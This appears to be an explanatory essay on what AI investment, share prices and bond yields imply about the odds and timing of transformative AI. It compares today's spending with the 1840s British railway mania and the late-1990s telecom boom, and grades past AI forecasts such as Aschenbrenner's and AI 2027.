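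Spending could also understate how much a company's productivity has risen, because a company with little competition may build less than it could in order to keep prices high. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* lists market power among the assumptions the method needs.

Wachter and Wachter's inference can eventually be checked against sales. Their paper puts the AI sector's yearly output at $870 billion before the boom and $2.34 trillion at the end of 2027, an increase of about $1.5 trillion. If the generative AI market doubled by the end of 2027, from nearly $200 billion a year to about $400 billion, it would equal just over a quarter of that increase. Better advertising and ordinary cloud services could supply some of the rest, since the model's "AI sector" includes everything the five companies do. But if the companies' total sales fall well short, the inferred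 boom will not have happened on the scale they expected.

### What share prices imply

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom after 2030. In May 2026, yearly dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of its price, a figure called the dividend yield. They assume that investors want a return of roughly 8% a year after inflation, made up of the 2.7% that a 30-year inflation-protected government bond pays and 5% as compensation for risk. A share's return is its dividend yield plus the growth rate of its dividends, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation.

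If AI booms accounted for all of that growth, the chance of a boom would be 7% / (2.69 − 1), or about 4% a year, which implies about a one-in-three chance of at least one boom in any ten years. The paper assumes a much higher chance, 50%, for 2029 and 2030.

Even 4% is probably too high, because it assumes AI causes all the dividend growth of 500 companies, most of which don't sell AI. If dividends would have grown by 2.5% a year anyway, AI accounts for only 4.5 percentage points of the growth, and the chance falls to 2.7%. If investors also require only 4% in extra return for taking risk, it falls to about 2%.

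The method also conflicts with another part of the paper. Wachter and Wachter get the 4% by holding investors' required return on shares fixed, but they later calculate that uncertain booms would raise it. In that version of the model, the higher required return exactly offsets the higher expected growth, so the ratio of share prices to consumption is the same with or without booms. If that version is right, economists cannot infer the chance of a boom from that ratio.

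The prices of individual AI companies are no easier to interpret. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. They might have thought it had a 7.5% chance of being worth $20 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, or they might have been confident that it would earn $60 billion a year and paid 25 times those earnings.

### Why expecting fast growth should raise interest rates

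People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people feel this way, lenders can charge more. Economists summarise this in a rule for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

real interest rate = time preference + curvature × growth of consumption

Time preference is how much more people value consumption this year than next year. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, someone who becomes 1% richer values an extra dollar about 1% less. With a time preference of 1% and a curvature of 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. With a curvature of 2, the rates would be 5% and 21%.

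Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Someone who sees a 5% chance each year that AI will kill everyone has less reason to save for retirement, which adds about five percentage points to the interest rate they would require to lend.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. If investors were wrong, people who expected AI sooner could profit by betting against long-term bonds. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose nearly 60% of its price if its real yield rose by three percentage points. But the bet pays off only when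 other investors change their minds, and a trader might have to cover losses for years before that happened.

Low yields are good evidence that investors don't consider AGI nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they consider it unlikely. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year without AGI. If AGI arrives in ten years, growth jumps to 20% a year for the following 20 years. Time preference is 1% and curvature is 1, as before.

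| Chance that AGI arrives in ten years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 8.0% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A 20% chance of AGI adds only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year real yield. If AGI comes, people end up about 37 times richer than they would have been, so a bond's fixed payment hardly matters to them. Almost all of the bond's price therefore comes from the possibility that AGI never arrives. A 20% chance of AGI cuts that price by about 20%, which is a small change in yield when spread over 30 years. The 30-year real yield of 2.7% in May 2026 is hard to reconcile with near-certainty of AGI by 2036, but it can't rule out a 20% chance, because nobody knows to within 0.7 points what the yield would have been without AI.

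Uncertainty also limits how much expected AI growth raises interest rates in Wachter and Wachter's model. Once AI makes up nearly the whole economy, a 4% yearly chance of a boom raises expected growth by about 3.7 percentage points. But at the moderate level of risk aversion the paper highlights, the interest rate on a safe bond rises only from 3.63% to 4.16%, or about half a point. People who dislike risk want savings in case the boom never comes, and their demand for safe bonds holds the rate down. With much lower risk aversion the rate would rise by almost two points, and with much higher risk aversion by less than a tenth of a point.

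The half-point figure does not include the 50% chances for 2029 and 2030. With a 50% chance and AI at 8% of the economy, the same formula gives a one-year interest rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. Two such years would add only about half a point to the average rate over ten years, so a short period in which AGI seems likely could barely show up in the yield of a long bond.

Economists also disagree about how closely growth and interest rates move together. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that there is more than one kind of economic growth. In some models, growth comes partly from new kinds of goods, and rates need not rise because people may want to save for products that don't exist yet.

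Historical evidence gives the standard rule some support. Chow and colleagues compared countries and found higher medium-term real rates where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. Economics writer Matthew Klein notes in his newsletter, The Overshoot, that real rates rose during the 1990s productivity boom, from a higher starting point than today's.

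Competition for wealth could also push interest rates up before AGI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth early because it will be worth more to them after AGI arrives. A year later, Maresca published a different model in which AGI could lower interest rates.

### How bond yields react to new AI models

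The level of interest rates depends on inflation, government borrowing and many other factors. To isolate the effect of AI, economists look at how bond yields change around the days when AI labs release new models.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields of ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. They then repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates to see how often chance alone would produce an equally large movement.

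Yields fell, the opposite of what the simple rule predicts for good news about growth. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks after the release. When Andrews and Farboodi looked only at the 15 trading days before and after the release, random dates matched the result about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. The result over the longer period is weaker, with random dates matching it 13% of the time, partly because that period includes more unrelated news.

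Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus forecasts to separate impressive releases from disappointing ones. The median forecast for AGI moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around those of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly showed no clear movement around either group.

Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (2026) uses much shorter periods, from the day before each AI release to the day after. It examines why the natural rate of interest has risen. This is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Four estimates based on bond prices rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. But in the short periods around 26 AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of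 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about AI therefore doesn't seem to explain the rise.

Christensen and Rudebusch took their dates from Andrews and Farboodi, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Christensen and Rudebusch show that the fall doesn't depend on using long periods, but not that it would appear around other events. Most of their results are also only marginally significant.

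The choice of laboratories also affects the results. Both studies mostly covered releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared closed releases with open-weight ones and found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. The overall effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than the effect measured from closed releases.

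Explanations for the fall in yields lead to opposite conclusions about growth. In a simple model with one typical consumer, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. That adds up to about 1.5 points over 30 releases, which would be a surprising loss of confidence in the economy during an AI boom. The fall could instead mean that each release made investors think extinction or limitless abundance was slightly less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several others.

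One possible explanation for falling yields is that AI news makes wealthy shareholders expect to be richer. They save a large share of any gain, partly in bonds, so yields could fall even though investors expect faster growth. This might also explain Björkegren's result, because an open model gives more of the benefit to users and less to the owners of AI companies.

The economist Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, argues in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good AI news makes government debt safer, because faster economic growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points, though the same post elsewhere gives about one point. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price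 of insurance against a US default around the releases, which is a problem for this explanation.

Lustig, Kung and Paron report that ten-year yields fell by 0.066 percentage points in the three days around a release. They estimate that about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth a year would be enough to cause that. If they are right, investors didn't have to become much more optimistic, and could have expected AI to make the economy grow slightly faster without thinking about AGI.

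Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since the releases affect bonds that have no direct connection to AI. Their results suggest that investors expect AI to matter for the whole economy. But we can't infer from the results when investors expect AGI, because the same reaction could reflect expectations of slightly faster growth, much slower growth or a lower risk of extinction.

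### Whether spending and bond prices disagree

Investment in AI has grown very quickly, but bond yields show no sign of explosive economic growth. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). This contrast may not reflect a real disagreement between technology companies and bond investors.

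The boom that Wachter and Wachter infer from spending adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030. With a curvature of 1, that would raise real interest rates by about 0.8 percentage points while the boom lasted. The natural rate has risen by more than that since its low, and Christensen and Rudebusch could not find the cause. Bond prices are therefore compatible with this boom and conflict only with the idea that the spending shows near-certainty about AGI.

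Yields rose in 2026, and by September long-term US government yields were at multi-year highs. The spending itself may be part of the reason. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes some of the increase to the many bonds that companies have sold to pay for data centres. Investors have limited money to lend, so all borrowers may have to offer higher yields. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that this effect is limited, because the technology companies' bonds have started to look riskier and so compete less directly with government debt. To the extent that the borrowing raised yields, the rise isn't independent evidence for the companies' expectations.

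A better test would compare bonds that mature at different times. The price gap between inflation-protected bonds maturing in early 2028 and early 2030 shows the real interest rate investors expect over the two years between. If they saw a 50% chance of a boom in each of the following years, as Wachter and Wachter assume, that rate should be at least two percentage points higher than the rates for earlier years. Heavy borrowing for data centres would be unlikely to raise the rate for just those two years.

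If the five companies' sales rise by something like $1.5 trillion a year and GDP growth picks up, their spending will have been a good guide to AI's economic value. If they have to write off large numbers of chips while growth stays the same, the more sceptical investors, who ignored the building boom, will have judged better than the companies. Growth could also accelerate without a rise in real interest rates, which would mean that low yields were never good evidence against AGI.

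## Whether large investors and forecasters have been right about dates before

Large investors have often correctly predicted that a new technology would matter but misjudged when it would pay off. The British railways of the 1840s and the American telecom networks of the late 1990s both became essential, but much later than their investors expected. AI forecasters, by contrast, have recently tended to expect progress later than it came.

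### British railways

In 1847 investors spent about £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, on building British railways. Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) puts this at more than twice the country's military spending. Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

Many Railway Mania investors expected dividends of 10% a year, which the best lines were already paying, and expected the network to grow from about 2,000 miles to at least 20,000 within a few years. By the end of 1850 it had 6,621 miles. It reached about 20,000 only around 1920, about 70 years later than they expected, according to Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*.

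They were also wrong about profits. The railways took in £12.7 million in 1850. If running costs used up 42% of that, as they had on earlier lines, investors earned about 3% on the £246 million they had put in. A 10% return would have required £42 million of revenue, or 8% of GDP. Revenue doubled over the next decade, but investors put in another £100 million, so the return in 1860 was only about 4.4%. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares were issued at £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by the end of 1849.

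Railway construction kept rising until 1847, two years after share prices peaked and investors lost confidence. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new line in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850, yet companies spent £13.1 million in 1850, the same as in 1845. They kept building because only a finished line would earn anything. Construction in 1847 was therefore a badly outdated measure of investors' confidence. AI capital spending could mislead in the same way, since it also follows decisions made years earlier.

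An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, ended better for investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable. In 1836 the promoters of six prominent lines promised profits of 10.3% a year. By 1843 the lines were earning 4.5%, mainly because they had cost twice as much as planned. There was good evidence in 1840 that the boom had failed, but dividends across the industry later rose to about 5–6%, more than government bonds paid.

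That success contributed to the next disaster. Railway supporters claimed that traffic on the 1830s lines had beaten every forecast. Passenger numbers had, but revenue had only roughly matched the forecasts, because most people made short trips. Investors in the 1840s could have checked this in published figures, as Odlyzko points out, and few did. (Economists still dispute whether railway shares were overpriced, and some find that prices followed dividends, growth and risk.)

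### American telecoms

Between 1996 and 2001, American telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Telecom investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown that fast for a while in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling about once a year.

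Internet traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 25,000-fold in four years. Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in that time and takes almost 15 years to grow 25,000-fold. So a company could be right that the internet would one day need all that fibre and still go bankrupt before the demand arrived, as WorldCom did in 2002. Online video started to use much more of the capacity later that decade.

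### How AI compares

The five largest American builders spent about 1.2% of US GDP on capex in 2025 and are on course for about 2.5% in 2026. The 2026 share would be well above the telecom peak and close to the share of GDP Britain spent on railways in 1845, two years before that boom peaked.

| Boom | Yearly spending as a share of GDP | What investors expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
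| British railways, 1830s | 2.0% at the peak in 1839 | Profits of 10–15% a year | About 5–6% by the mid-1840s |
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% at the peak in 1847 | Dividends of 10%, and 20,000 miles within a few years | A return of about 3% in 1850, and 20,000 miles around 1920 |
| American telecoms, 1996–2001 | About 1.5% at the peak | Traffic that doubled every 100 days | Traffic doubled about once a year |
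| American AI builders | 1.2% in 2025, about 2.5% in 2026 | Strong demand, AGI or both within a few years | Not yet known |

The AI figures include warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and sites abroad. Counting only spending above the companies' 2022 level gives about 0.7% of GDP in 2025 and 2% in 2026, which still exceeds the telecom peak.

The size of these booms is a poor guide to whether investors had the date right. The 1830s railway boom was bigger than the telecom boom relative to the economy, and it paid off sooner. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, studied a larger sample of about 200 booms that needed physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. That is a good reason to worry about AI shares, but a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late, since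 a technology can keep improving while its investors lose money.

Unlike the earlier busts, AI already has paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now operating. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. British railway revenue grew by only about 16% a year between 1845 and 1850, while the network grew by about 22% a year.

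A bigger difference is that chips don't last as long as fibre. Fibre laid in 2000 was still in the ground when people started watching video online, but a chip bought today will have lost almost all its value by 2036. If AGI arrives then, its developers will have to buy new chips.

In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked three historians of bubbles about the common view that the railway mania lost investors their money but gave Britain its railways. They were less optimistic. The argument is weaker still for AI, because a data centre built ten years too early leaves much less behind than a railway. But a glut of chips would clear faster than a glut of fibre. If companies stopped buying chips for three years, the ones they already had would lose more than half their value.

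### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts turned out

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is easy to check because it gives growth rates as well as dates. He projected that the largest cluster would grow about 3.2-fold a year, total AI investment would double every year, and AI revenue at the leading company would double every six months. We can use these rates to convert a gap in size into months ahead of or behind his schedule. In mid-2025, for example, the largest known training clusters drew about half as much power as his schedule implied, which put them about seven months behind.

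| | Forecast in 2024 | Outcome by late 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2026 | About $500 billion | The five largest American builders are spending about $640 billion more than in 2022 | About four months ahead |
| AI investment in 2027 | Over $1 trillion | Nine cloud companies expect over $1.5 trillion of capex | Probably on time or early |
| AI revenue at one company | $100 billion a year by about mid-2026 | Anthropic was at $81 billion in late November | About seven months behind |
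| Largest cluster | 1 GW in 2026, for tens of billions of dollars | Colossus 2 has 1.25 GW and cost $35.8 billion | On time |
| AI that can do an AI researcher's job | Plausible by 2027 | OpenAI is aiming for March 2028 | Not yet known |

These are very good forecasts for two and a half years ahead. The investment forecast may have been too cautious, since Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment to pass $1 trillion in 2026. The cluster forecast was right about the size of the largest site but less clearly right about its use, because Colossus 2 may not be used as a whole to train one model. The revenue result depends on what counts as AI revenue, since Microsoft or Google might have more than Anthropic if enough of their cloud sales counted.

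Aschenbrenner also predicted model capabilities well. Dubach credits him with predicting that models would improve by thinking longer before they answer. OpenAI released its first model of this kind a few months later. He also expected models to master a test of graduate-level science within a model generation or two. A leading model scored 60% when he wrote, and by May 2026 the best score was 94%.

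His political forecasts have been less accurate. He expected the US government to tighten controls on chip exports and to bring the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. By May 2026 the laboratories were still competing with each other and the controls had loosened. Steady trends in chips and spending seem to have been much easier to predict than government decisions. The difficulty of predicting an AGI date is probably somewhere in between, because the date depends on both steady growth in compute and unsolved research problems.

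### Who underestimated AI

Most other forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

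| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
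| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's, so the typical error was even larger. The largest error was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

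Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too low because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he only half expected the faster pace to last. WorldCom made the opposite mistake by assuming that a burst of fast growth would continue. Both assumptions were reasonable at the time, and a forecaster has no reliable way to tell during a burst of growth whether it will last.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached only about $130 billion by late November. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

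Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. In March 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in a year. Daring Fireball saved the prediction to mock a year later, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that the prediction had been more oversimplified than wrong.

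If the same rule held for AGI, Amodei's prediction of one to two years from January 2026 would become one to six years, or early 2027 to early 2032. Hassabis's prediction of two to three years from October 2026 would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule comes from short-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it works for longer ones, so a leader who was only a few months late on coding tools could still be decades off on AGI.

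*AI 2027* has also done well for a scenario that many readers thought extreme. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

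Lifland and Kokotajlo think compute and research staff will grow more slowly, so before counting any help from AI in research, they expect somewhat later dates than this arithmetic gives. Dividing by the pace so far also assumes that the later steps are no harder than the early ones. The scenario's early predictions were mostly about test scores, revenue and compute, but its later ones involve AI taking over AI research, which is much harder to extrapolate.

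### Why a good record on spending doesn't settle AGI's date

Spending is the easiest of these to predict, because a few companies decide it and announce much of it in advance. Revenue is harder, since it depends on customers. Test scores directly measure what AI can do, but only on tasks that someone has turned into a test, and AGI would have to do most other tasks too. The forecasters who were much too low on mathematics were still right about GDP and employment, so test scores can rise much faster than expected without a larger economic effect than expected.

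Accurate forecasts of the first three are still some evidence that AGI is close, because fast progress is more likely if it is. Suppose a reader gives AGI within five years a 25% chance, and thinks the progress of the past two years was twice as likely if AGI is that close. The chance rises to 40%. Spending, revenue and test scores are largely one piece of evidence, because better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips help make better models. Doubling the odds separately for each would wrongly raise the chance to 73%.

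Past AGI forecasts are not yet much use for judging forecasters. Since AGI hasn't arrived, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can yet show that a forecast was too late. A list of failed predictions would make people who predict early dates look bad even if AGI were a year away.

### The odds on a trillion-dollar cluster

In February 2026, the market *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* on the forecasting website Manifold, which covers Aschenbrenner's largest cluster, stood at 65%. Manifold traders bet play money, and this market was small enough that a few of them could have moved the odds a long way.

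The question resolves yes if the computers and infrastructure used to train one model are worth more than $1 trillion at any time before 2031, after depreciation and without adjusting for inflation. Buildings, cooling and networking count, but power plants don't. The computers must be networked but needn't synchronise at every step of training, so several distant sites could count together.

Depreciation makes the target harder to reach. If a company spent the same amount each year for three years and its equipment lost 25% of its value annually, it would have to spend about $1.3 trillion in total. The target is easier to reach if several sites can be counted together. Anthropic reportedly plans to have more than 15 GW in 2028, which would cost at least $450–660 billion to build at Epoch AI's typical prices. But that capacity would count only if Anthropic used all of it to train one model,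 and the company needs much of it to serve customers.

An earlier market, Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, used the same terms for a cluster costing a tenth as much and was trading at 83% in July 2025. It is more relevant to Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast, because he thought a cluster costing about $100 billion would probably be enough for AGI. The market covers only whether someone will build and use such a cluster, so a trader could be sure of that and still think Aschenbrenner is wrong that it would be enough for AGI.
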